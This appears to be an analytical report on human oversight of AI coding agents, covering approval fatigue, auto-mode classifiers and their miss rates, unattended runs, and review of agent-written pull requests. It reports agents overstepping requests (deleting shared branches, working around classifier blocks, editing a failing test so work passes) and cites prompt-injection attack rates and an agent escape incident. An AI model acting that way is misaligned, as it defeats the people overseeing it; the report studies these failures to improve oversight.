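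To estimate how much of the extra code came from the tools, the researchers compared 192 engineers who adopted coding agents with 74 who didn't during the same period. Output rose sharply after adoption, and human and AI code didn't differ significantly on measures of quality, such as how often someone later deleted or reversed the code. But the engineers chose when to adopt the agents, and those with ambitious projects had more reason to. The engineers also work under unusual expectations. One employee described an "eternal pressure" to move fast and use Claude for everything (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention*).

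### Waiting, reading and meta-work

In interactive sessions, the agent spent about 80% of the elapsed time waiting for people, so it worked for about 12 minutes of an hour-long session. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports this correctly in the article, but the summary line above it makes a different claim, that waiting for people causes 80% of delays.

Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention now limits what agents produce. The waiting time alone is weak evidence for this. An idle agent uses no tokens, and someone with five open sessions, each idle 80% of the time, still has one running on average. Keeping agents waiting may be a sensible way to protect the time of the person, who is the more expensive worker. The waiting time also doesn't measure how closely people supervise agents, because they may spend the 48 idle minutes reading carefully, attending a meeting or answering questions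 from four other agents.

The researchers' estimates of reading time support their conclusion better. Financial Express reports that reading everything interactive sessions produce would take engineering and research staff 424 hours a week, finance and accounting staff 43, and sales staff 35. An engineer reading for 40 hours a week would get through less than a tenth of it.

Wilmers and colleagues estimate that non-technical employees in general would need half the working week to read everything agents write. Some press reports wrongly said that these employees actually spend that much time reading it.

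Employees have responded with what the study calls meta-work: writing instructions for agents, building tools to monitor them, coordinating several at once and checking their results. Its share of interactive sessions with Claude rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. These figures don't measure how much of their working time employees spend on it.

The number of meta-work sessions must have grown faster than their share, because total use was also rising. If 100 sessions had become 300, meta-work would have gone from 10 sessions to 66 and everything else from 90 to 234. Some meta-work saves attention later. For example, a sales manager who has Claude build a page that lists only the failed runs no longer needs to open the successful ones. Other meta-work is overhead, such as rewriting an instruction that an agent keeps getting wrong. The published share includes both kinds.

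Agents haven't freed people from coordinating with each other either. The median Anthropic employee spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. The company had tripled in size over that year, which alone would lead to more meetings, but the increase was still 16% among technical staff who don't manage anyone.

### Research that AI leads

Anthropic and OpenAI also publish figures for how much AI research their own models carry out. Anthropic reported in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from under 1% in February. This category, labeled AL4, covers work that Claude leads under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The rise is large enough that many random errors would not erase it, but the 26% figure could still be too high if the models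 tend to rate work that a person directed as led by Claude.

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached a milestone it had set itself, an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that over half of the successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed human intervention.

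The two companies' figures could both be true of the same laboratory. Suppose AI leads 26 of a laboratory's 100 research tasks, all successfully, and people step in during 14 of those 26. The laboratory could report that AI leads 26% of its research and also that more than half of the AI's successful tasks needed help. Only the 12 tasks that the AI completed without help would count as delegation.

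OpenAI's figure also leaves out failed tasks. If 60 of 100 attempts succeed and a person helps with 32 of those, agents finish 28 unaided, and some of the 32 might have failed without that help.

### What 58 customers described

Few companies resemble an AI laboratory, so interviews with Anthropic's customers add useful evidence. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (November 2026) is based on 66 interviews that three Anthropic researchers held at 58 American firms that use Claude. The firms included law practices, dental groups, hedge funds and a trucking company. The researchers rated nearly 300 uses of AI by how much value people reported and how much the firm had to change to get it.

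According to Inc. Russia, the firm produced more or better work in 55% of these uses and saw no clear benefit in 19%. In 5% of uses, checking the output cancelled out the time saved, and in another 6% a different stage of the work became the bottleneck. The most common obstacle was the volume of output that people had to check (49 mentions), followed by staff resistance (43) and the need for expert review and testing (42). Regulation came up only four times.

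It can be hard to tell whether staff are resisting automation or carefully reviewing its output. One firm expected automation to cut its planned hires for processing applications by 90%. But its staff kept spending more than ten minutes checking each application, when two minutes were supposed to be enough. If an application had taken 20 minutes by hand, a two-minute check would save 90% of the labour and a ten-minute check only half. The staff may have been protecting their jobs or using the extra time to find mistakes, and a manager who looks only at time per application can't know which.

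Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds* reports that one company interviewed described an automated approval process meant to double the output of its expert reviewers. The reviewers resisted it, and the company's leadership considered offering them gift cards.

The interviews also suggest that AI delegation replaces new hires and contractors more often than existing employees. Only two firms said that AI had eliminated a role entirely and cost someone a job, while about two thirds hired fewer people than they otherwise would have. Nine cut back on contractors, and one financial firm dropped well over a hundred overseas data processors and developers. Qubit's *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026) reports the researchers' explanation that firms had outsourced tasks that were easy to describe precisely, and that a task they can describe to a distant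 contractor can also be described to an AI system. In these cases, employees had already delegated the work and now brief an agent instead of a person. A chat log would record a new directive request without showing that the employee's own part had barely changed.

Other firms gave agents work that nobody had been doing. A dental office had an agent answer late-night calls that used to go to voicemail.

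Interviews also miss some things because workers choose to hide them. One manager complained that employees who saved ten hours a week with AI used the time to walk their dogs. Another uses AI to measure how much each person gets done per hour and reviews the results every morning. *The underlying approach was to shift people's jobs toward the tasks* (Cawley, 2026) reports that pressure from leaders to use AI can make workers feel watched. Workers who feel watched have a reason to understate the time they save, while Anthropic's engineers had a reason to overstate it because their employer sells the tool.

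The most valuable uses usually came where firms reorganised jobs. Some firms gave one person or a small team responsibility for a whole process, so developers also helped design the product and talk to customers. Where firms only handed out licences, people tended to settle for single-task uses. These comparisons rely on interviews, mostly without financial records to confirm them. The researchers chose firms for variety rather than at random, and every firm was a customer, so they didn't hear from any that had given up on Claude.

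### Independent evidence on firms

Outside surveys cover more firms in less detail. McKinsey found that more large firms were scaling up agents, but about half of the leaders KPMG surveyed had cut back projects that cost more to run than they were worth.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, suggests one reason why heavy use of AI may earn firms less than they hoped. The study follows more than 500,000 developers on GitHub. According to Diario TI's summary of the revised version, successive generations of AI tools are associated with a cumulative rise of 240% in commits, 80% in projects and 30% in released versions. The effect shrinks as the work gets closer to something a customer can use. This fits the interviews, in which firms said that code review, decisions and sales had to keep pace with faster programming. The researchers had no product to sell, but they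 compared matched groups of developers, which is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment.

Outside data also show a smaller effect on staffing. Six AI-based startups among Anthropic's customers estimated that without AI they would need, on average, four times as many employees, which implies that AI makes them about 75% smaller. Kim and Koning's *AI-Native Firms*, a working paper from Harvard Business School, finds that such startups have about 25% fewer staff than comparable companies. The founders compared their businesses with imagined versions that used no AI, while the paper compares startups with real competitors, many of which probably use some AI too.

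## Human approval and interruption while the agent works

A chat model's reply has no effect until the person acts on it. Suppose the developer at the online shop asks a chat model for a command that removes old discount codes from the shop's database. The model writes one that deletes every code created before 1 January. She reads it and remembers that the shop sold gift codes in December that stay valid until summer. She asks for a version that deletes only expired codes, and runs it. She could have run the first command without reading it, but the model couldn't reach the database itself, so she had a chance to catch the mistake.

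An agent can access the database, so if she types "Remove the old discount codes", it might write the same faulty command and run it within seconds. Several kinds of check can replace her review of the command.

The agent could ask permission before each action. Claude Code originally did this by default, requiring approval for every file it wrote and every command it ran, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. The deletion might be the sixth request she sees, shown as one line of code, and she would have to notice the wrong date condition before approving it.

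The agent could also write a plan and change nothing until she approves it. A mistake like "Delete all codes created before 1 January" is much easier to catch in English than in code. But a plan can't cover what the agent discovers later. If the database blocks the deletion because past orders refer to those codes, the agent might decide to delete the orders too.

Limits on tools and files don't depend on her noticing anything. She could give the agent a copy of the database, or let it read the real one but not change it. The gift codes are then safe whatever command the agent writes, but she has to carry out the deletion herself.

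She could also let the agent work and interrupt if something looks wrong. This works for mistakes that happen slowly, such as an agent rewriting twenty files in the wrong style. A deletion takes less than a second, so to stop one she would have to see the command while the agent was still writing it.

Finally, the agent could ask whether "old" means expired or created before this year. She can answer in a few seconds, but the agent first has to notice that the word has two meanings.

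People combine these checks. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Some set limits in advance, some followed the work as it happened and some reviewed it afterwards. How closely they checked depended on risk, trust and time pressure.

### Approval and interruption by experience

The best data on how people supervise a running agent come from Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code. At that time, Claude Code still asked for approval by default, so users had to change a setting to let it run without asking.

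| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approve | about 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns the user interrupts | about 5% (around 10 sessions) | about 9% |

Anthropic interprets the two increases as a change of strategy. New users check each action before it happens, so they rarely need to step in. Experienced users let the agent run and intervene when something goes wrong, which the company takes as a sign of "some form of active monitoring". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts this interpretation and concludes that oversight changes form with experience rather than disappearing. The Decoder, however, wrote that experienced users don't intervene much more often than new ones. Both descriptions fit the numbers, since the interruption rate nearly doubles but 91% of turns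 still run without an interruption.

The experienced users in this study were also unusually heavy users. The data cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the results five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. As with long-standing chat users, the difference between them and newer users may come partly from who they are rather than from practice.

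### Whether interruption means monitoring

Anthropic's interpretation holds only if the extra interruptions come from sessions in which people auto-approve, but the study reports the two rates separately. For example, experienced users might auto-approve 40% of their sessions and interrupt 4% of turns in those sessions but 12.3% in the rest. If all sessions had the same number of turns, the overall rate would be the published 9%, even though people interrupt less often when they auto-approve. A breakdown of interruptions by approval setting would show whether this is happening.

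Users who interrupt the agent more often can also stop it less often overall, because refusing a permission request stops it too. Suppose the agent asks for permission three times per turn and people refuse 3% of requests, the rate Anthropic reported later in 2026. Over 100 turns, a new user who approves by hand stops the agent 14 times, by refusing 9 requests and interrupting 5 turns. A user who auto-approves everything and interrupts 9 turns stops it 9 times.

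People's reasons for interrupting further weaken the case for monitoring. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by cause, though the categories don't cover every case.

| Why people interrupted Claude | Share | Why Claude stopped itself | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% | To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
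| Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% | To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% | To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% | To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To change the requirements | 5% | To get approval before acting | 11% |

Only the top row on the left clearly involves a person reviewing the work and finding a problem with it. If the mix of reasons is the same at every level of experience, such interruptions rise from 1.6% of turns for new users to 2.9% for experienced ones. That is a much smaller increase than the rise from 5% to 9% for all interruptions, and it includes cases where the person only remembered a detail they had left out. "Doing too much" might include an agent that was about to delete something, but the same category also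 includes agents that hung.

These interruption rates don't show how many harmful actions people catch, because people interrupt only when they notice a problem. If the agent deletes the gift codes and reports that it has removed the old ones, the user has no reason to interrupt and the log records no problem. Measuring how well people monitor the agent would require knowing how many serious mistakes it made and what share of them led to an interruption. The interruption rate could also rise with experience because experienced users bring harder tasks, on which the agent goes wrong more often. Anthropic acknowledges this possibility in a footnote. It adds that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it, so the same habits may not develop in other fields.

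Accounts from Anthropic's customers suggest some heavy users monitor their agents very little. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who keeps three or four sessions open and checks in when he needs to. A manager at Garner Health says employees no longer have to monitor their agents for hours. These accounts date from after Anthropic introduced automated screening, so they don't refute a description of early 2026. But they fit Anthropic's internal records, in which agents spend most of an interactive session waiting for someone to come back.

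I think experienced users give up approving actions but keep some control, though we can't tell from the February data whether that control is as good as the approval they gave up.

### When the agent asks

Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic treats this as an important kind of oversight because it doesn't rely on anyone watching, but warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

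About half of the agent's stops are to find out what the person wants (35% to offer a choice of approach and 13% to clarify a vague request). Another third happen because the agent can't continue without something it lacks, such as a password or a test result. Only 11% are to request approval before an action.

Agents are also least likely to ask questions in some of the cases that matter most. An agent that mistakes a real database for a test copy deletes the data without asking because it has no doubts. The share of dangerous actions preceded by a question would be a better measure than the number of questions, but calculating it also requires the missing total of serious mistakes.

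Anthropic has since changed the default setting, which probably makes questions rarer. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*, the new default nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions explicitly rely on them. The February figures therefore come from an agent that probably asked more questions than the one most people now start with.

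### Approval fatigue

Permission requests fail as a safeguard if people approve them without reading. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission requests. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high acceptance rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. If 97% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would accept 97% of them. Anthropic has better evidence that users pay attention. Users of the same product reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they evidently read some of what they are shown. Even so, users often reject a plan because they want a step changed, which reflects their preferences more than any danger in the plan.

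The way tools present requests explains part of the difference. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval requests in commercial products show only the raw command on a single line, while plans and file edits come with much more information. The raw command may not show what the user is approving. In an example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a request to run a Python setup script looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains.

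That study examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. Weak review by the user contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval request didn't give enough information to judge the action. At least six involved both. The reports cover only cases in which something went wrong, so they can't show how risky automatic approval is per session.

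Anthropic paid for an experiment to test whether people catch dangerous permission requests. A research vendor recruited 1,053 professional testers, who each worked on a coding task in an environment built for the study. Partway through, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

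The testers were not risking their own files, so they had less reason to care than a developer at work, and the rate among people working on their own projects could well be higher. Anthropic also had an interest in a low figure, since it later made automated screening the default in place of human approval. The fall from 17% to 5% is harder to explain by low stakes, since the testers had equally little at risk at both points, though those who reached 50 requests may have differed from the rest.

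Salerno and colleagues cite a smaller experiment by Yan with a similar result. In it, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions, and a person had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far. Yan also tested rules that participants wrote in advance, which blocked even less than approval of each action did. People seem to find it hard to foresee what an agent will try.

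Because reviewers tire, asking for approval more often can make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) shows this with a mathematical model in which every request makes the reviewer a little less attentive. As a rough illustration using Anthropic's two rates, suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, 20 of them dangerous and evenly spread. If it asks about every action, the reviewer catches 17% of the dangerous ones in the first 50 requests and 5% after that, or about one in total. If software forwards only the 50 riskiest actions, and these include 16 of the dangerous ones, the reviewer catches nearly three of the 20, which is still poor. The result also depends on how well the software picks the 50.

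An attacker could exploit the same weakness. The Singapore Consensus cites work at Google DeepMind on possible attacks that would wear reviewers down with requests or show them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions. Fatigue also affects reviews of finished work. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that people who repeatedly reviewed agents' finished code approved more of it as they gained experience.

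Many users had stopped approving by hand before Anthropic changed the default. By June 2026, 62% of users had either used the mode that skips permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its own staff had pre-approved every command beginning with "python". Salerno and colleagues advise companies not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because the person may only be tired of being asked.

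### A model in place of the reviewer

Both companies now offer a second model that decides on the person's behalf. Anthropic launched its version, auto mode, in March 2026. On 14 August, Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans. It has since become the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan.

In auto mode, the agent can read files and edit project files without a check. Most other actions go to the second model, the classifier. In the version Anthropic described in March, a quick first pass flagged anything suspicious, and the classifier then reasoned about the flagged cases before deciding. It saw the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent couldn't persuade it to approve an action.

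In the discount code example, the classifier would compare the deletion command with the request, "Remove the old discount codes". It should block the command because the request is vague and the deletion is permanent. Anthropic gives a very similar example, in which an agent deleted shared branches of a project after someone asked it to "clean up old branches". After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code starts asking the person for approval again.

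OpenAI's Codex works freely inside a restricted area called a sandbox, and an automated reviewer judges only its requests to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and 720 go to the reviewer. The reviewer approves 713 and refuses seven. Codex finds another way in four of those seven cases and stops to ask the user in the other three, so the user answers three requests instead of 720.

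These reviewers let dangerous actions through much more often in some tests than in others. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), the first independent evaluation of auto mode, reports a far worse result than any from the companies.

| System and test | Dangerous actions missed | Who measured |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, 52 real actions that exceeded what staff had asked for | 17% | Anthropic |
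| Auto mode, 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% | Anthropic |
| Auto mode, 253 actions on deliberately ambiguous tasks | 81% | Ji and colleagues |
| Auto mode, the commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% | Anthropic |
| Auto mode, artificial attacks, after improvements | 7%, down from 12% | Apollo Research, working with Anthropic |
| Codex reviewer, artificial cases of an overeager agent | 9.7% | Trębacz and colleagues |
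| Codex reviewer, artificial attacks through hidden instructions | 0.7% | Trębacz and colleagues |

The 17% comes from nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the test leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Those may also be the hardest for a classifier to recognise.

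Ji and colleagues built tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the target, scope or risk was not, like the request to remove old codes. Their 81% has two main causes. In 36.8% of the cases, the agent made the change by editing a project file, which auto mode allows without a classifier check. The classifier also missed 70.3% of the dangerous actions among the 160 it checked. It blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. The researchers attribute the gap between their figure and Anthropic's 17% to the different workload and don't see a contradiction. Neither figure measures how common ambiguous requests are in ordinary work.

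In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly determined that the user had agreed to it. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" as consent to overwrite the project's shared history.

Auto mode did much better than people in the direct comparison. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands in the testers' study, including 800 that a tester had approved, while the testers caught only six that it had missed. Requiring both to approve would have raised the share of blocked commands only from 89% to 89.6%. But these commands were clearly dangerous, which favoured the classifier. Its performance rarely declines with repetition, but it often misjudges whether the user has consented to an action. A fair test of that weakness would also give the ambiguous tasks to people.

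Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of the flagged sessions in auto mode. Users had chosen the mode themselves, so the difference may not be due to the mode. The software may also flag harmless sessions more readily in auto mode, perhaps because they contain blocked commands, which would lower the auto-mode share even if both modes were equally safe.

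In a third comparison, Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, tested attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads. It made 720 attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But with all permission checks off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%, or about two attacks in 2,160 if the average covers the same three models. Because the models resisted nearly all the attacks without auto mode, the comparison shows little about how much protection auto mode adds. The effect of a reviewer is easier to see in the Codex results, where attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with the automatic reviewer.

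Anthropic's advice on auto mode has shifted. In March it called auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action, and intended it mainly for those who would otherwise skip the checks. In August it made auto mode the default on individual and team plans for users who had not set a different one, reasoning that the typical user doesn't review carefully. Both statements can be true, but the minority who do review carefully must now switch back to manual approval. Anthropic still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

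Neither company claims that its reviewer is foolproof. Trębacz and colleagues report that their reviewer approved commands after testers misled it, and they warn that it isn't designed to catch a model that deliberately hides its aims. Such a model could make a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check its actions.

### Runs with nobody present

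In a non-interactive run, nobody can approve an action, answer a question or interrupt. The remaining controls are the instruction someone wrote beforehand, limits on what the agent can access, and software that screens or records what it does.

Suppose the shop's developer uses a script to start an agent every night to report on expired discount codes. In current versions of Claude Code, such a run starts in manual mode unless the script sets a different mode. Since no one is there to give approval, any action that needs it fails unless she has allowed it in advance. If she allows the agent only to read the table of codes and write one report, any attempt to delete the gift codes will fail.

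She could instead start the run in auto mode and rely on the classifier. This lets the agent handle situations she didn't foresee, but removes a safeguard that an interactive session has. In March, Anthropic described a design that ended a non-interactive run after repeated blocks. According to the current documentation, the blocked action doesn't run but Claude keeps working. An agent may therefore spend the rest of the night looking for a way around a block, although the classifier checks most of what it tries.

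OpenAI's Codex separates the two kinds of control more strictly. The documentation page *Auto-review* explains that the reviewer handles only actions for which Codex would otherwise ask a person for approval. If a company sets approvals to "never", the reviewer has nothing to review, and safety depends on the limits of the sandbox.

Limits work well when the job is predictable, as with the nightly report, which needs the same two permissions every time. An agent that investigates whatever broke overnight may need to read logs, restart a service or change a setting, and the developer can't list these actions in advance without also allowing many she would rather block. Passi and Singh (2026) argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that agents act so fast and across so many systems that a small mistake can spread, so a human reviewer isn't enough protection. Their argument is stronger still when no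 one is reviewing the agent's actions.

An interactive run can also go unattended for hours, even though product settings distinguish it from a non-interactive one. The engineer at Nuro started an agent at 10 p.m. that worked until 5 a.m. and left him three proposed code changes. He could in principle have interrupted it, but it was as unattended as a scheduled job. Vorwerck reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default, so such sessions are likely to become more common.

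Neither company has published error rates specifically for unattended runs, so the largest gap in the evidence is where people have the fewest chances to step in. METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a security evaluation had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July.

### Whether every action should need approval

Anthropic argued in its February study that governments shouldn't require people to approve every action an agent takes. It wrote that such a rule would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It would prefer rules that focus on whether people can monitor the agent effectively and intervene.

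The company has a commercial interest in this view, since agents that rarely stop get more done. It reports that team and enterprise customers who adopted auto mode ship about 25% more code changes. But the evidence since February supports its argument against a law that multiplies approval requests, which would do little good if people catch 5% of dangerous commands after 50 requests. Its claim that people will monitor and intervene instead is based on the interruption rates, which don't show how much harm anyone prevents.

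The case for requiring approval is strongest for actions that nobody can undo. Interrupting an agent after it has emailed every customer is too late, but a person who must approve the email first can stop it. Requiring approval also makes a particular person responsible for the decision. A security guideline in PromptRiskDB, a database of AI threats, recommends that a person approve an agent's actions before it takes them. Under the guideline, other software may help, but a human should make the final decision. The guideline notes that this is burdensome and so allows minimal oversight for minor, repetitive tasks.

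The two positions overlap, because even this guideline doesn't call for equal scrutiny of every action. They differ mainly on whether a rule should name actions that always need human approval. Some of Anthropic's customers have made such rules. The engineer at Nuro reviews the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. The manager at Garner Health doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto checks each action by hand when he works on live infrastructure. All three kept approval for a few consequential actions and dropped it for the rest, which also reduces the fatigue of handling many requests.

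Fatigue is a reason to improve approval requests as well as reduce their number. Salerno and colleagues recommend that requests show whether an action can be reversed and separate what the agent is allowed to do from what the user meant it to do. "Delete 212 codes, 40 of them still valid, with no backup" would give the shop's developer a much better chance of catching the problem than a line of database code. It is unknown whether such wording would raise the catch rate enough, because the testers in Anthropic's experiment saw ordinary requests.

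European law is closer to Anthropic's position than to requiring human approval for every action. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use, with measures that suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware that they may trust it too much, overrule or reverse its output, and stop it. Under the article, only systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, generally require two competent people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it.

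These duties don't apply yet, because an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them along with the other obligations for high-risk systems. Systems that are high-risk because of their use now have until 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. This group includes recruitment tools, credit scoring and some systems in education and policing, according to Holistic AI's *The EU AI Act's deadline moved to 2027. Yours didn't*. For AI built into products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices and lifts, the deadline is 2 August 2028. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* also gives December 2027 and August 2028.

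An agent that screens job applicants would count as high-risk, while one that tidies a shop's discount codes normally would not. If the screening agent also sends the rejections, a stop button can't recall emails that have already gone out. The obvious way to keep the decision reversible is to have a recruiter approve each rejection before it is sent. But a recruiter who clicks through 200 rejections a day would hardly satisfy the requirement to stay alert to the risk of trusting the system too much.

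## Human review of finished agent work

When nobody stops an agent while it works, the first human check is on the finished result. In software, this usually happens at the pull request, which a reviewer can merge into the project, send back for changes or close.

Suppose the developer at the online shop asks a cloud agent to add gift cards. Forty minutes later, it returns a pull request with 300 changed lines. Early in the run, the agent assumed that discount codes work on gift cards, so a customer with a 20% code can buy a $50 card for $40. If the developer had been watching, she could have corrected the mistake in one sentence. By the time she opens the pull request, 200 of the lines depend on the assumption.

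She may also miss it. An older test failed during the run because it expected prepaid items to sell at full price, and the agent changed the expected price from 50 to 40. The pull request shows one altered number in a test file but not the failure that led to the change. If the service keeps a log, she can look up the failure, but that takes some of the time she hoped to save by delegating.

Reading the 300 lines also takes time she could spend briefing other agents, and meanwhile the agents already running produce more for her to review. At Anthropic, agents already write far more than the engineers could read.

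### How many agents one person can run

Researchers who study people controlling several robots have a formula for how far one person's attention stretches. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, base it on how long a robot can work alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level, and how much attention it then needs. Applied to agents, it is

agents per person = (time an agent can run alone / attention it then needs) + 1.

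If an agent runs alone for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention, one person can run 10/2 + 1 = 6 agents at once. While the first agent works, she attends to each of the other five for 2 minutes, then returns to the first just as it stops. The table shows how this number changes under different assumptions.

| Situation | Calculation | Whole agents |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes alone, 2 minutes of attention | 10/2 + 1 | 6 |
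| Review takes 5 minutes | 10/5 + 1 | 3 |
| 2-minute review, plus 1 minute to recall what the agent was doing | 10/3 + 1 | 4 |
| Agent runs four times as long and leaves four times as much to read | 40/8 + 1 | 6 |
| Faster agent does the same work in 5 minutes | 5/2 + 1 | 3 |
| Reviewer glances at the result for 10 seconds | 600/10 + 1 | 61 |

Longer runs don't raise the number of agents one person can supervise if review time grows in proportion. Faster agents lower it because they need review sooner. Olsen and Goodrich likewise point out that a designer can lengthen the time a robot works alone simply by slowing it down. The number of agents is therefore a poor measure of what a person gets done. However many agents they start, someone who spends 2 minutes on each review can finish at most 30 an hour, and someone who spends 5 minutes can finish at most 12.

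The formula also assumes that the person attends to each agent the moment it needs her. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting time to the attention in the denominator. A drone waits when its operator is busy with another one or hasn't noticed that it needs her. In their simulation, where one person supervised four drones, including the waits cut predicted capacity by up to 67%, mostly because of problems operators hadn't noticed. Even in a highly automated version, where operators only stepped in for exceptions, the cut was 36%. These cuts would reduce a capacity of six agents to about two and just under four, respectively.

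Six agents would also keep the developer busy every minute. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. The developer could run four agents and stay within that limit.

Waiting is less serious for a coding agent than for a drone, since an idle agent mostly loses time. Missed errors are more serious because an agent that has misunderstood the request may still report that it has finished, whereas an operator can see on a map that a drone is off course. In the last row of the table, the formula counts a ten-second glance as all the attention the agent needed, so careless review raises the person's calculated capacity tenfold.

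*Fan-Out Revisited*, a 2025 conference paper from robotics, addresses part of this problem with a model that separates how long a robot can work alone from how long a person thinks it can. It reports that the two most common older models both overestimate how many robots a person can run. The wider the gap between the robot's ability and the person's estimate, the further the real number falls below the theoretical one. In the gift-card example, the agent went wrong within minutes, but the developer only came back after forty minutes.

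### A firm that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company during a rapid rise in AI-written code. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. The company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, and no company employee took part in the analysis.

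| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median lines changed | 35 | 61 |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The first row shows a 2.09-fold increase, which He and colleagues calculated for the 564 developers with at least three active months. This figure includes the effects of whatever else changed at the company over the same period. Their main estimate, based on comparing each developer with colleagues in the same month, is a 1.46-fold increase due to AI. Two stricter methods gave increases of only about 14% and 18%. The 18% increase was not statistically significant, but both methods probably understate an effect that grows with use. The direction of the effect is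 therefore much more certain than its size.

Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold, partly because more people were submitting them, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. For every 100 pull requests before, there were now 310. Of these, about 65 drew a written comment from a human reviewer, up from 39, which roughly matches the growth in reviewers. The number merged or closed without any human review rose from 11 to about 99. People therefore wrote more review comments in total, but most of the additional pull requests received no written comment from a human.

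When people did review AI-written code, they don't seem to have rushed it through. After the mandate, pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to decision than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They also received about 9% more human comments. The company assigned the labels itself, so the labelled pull requests may have differed from the others in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

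### Whether flat reverts mean sound review

A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one, usually because the earlier one broke something. The share of pull requests that were reverts stayed flat or fell slightly at the company, which could mean that the remaining human review, the automated reviewers and the tests caught as much as before. It could also mean that the code contains faults that nobody has found.

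The revert rate can stay the same while reviewers miss more faults. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pull requests contain a serious fault. Reviewers catch 60, and people later notice and revert 20 of the other 40, so the revert rate is 2%. A year later, with the same number of faulty pull requests, reviewers catch only 30. Because fewer people now know the code well, they again notice and revert only 20 of those that were missed. The revert rate is still 2%, but undiscovered faults have risen from 20 to 50.

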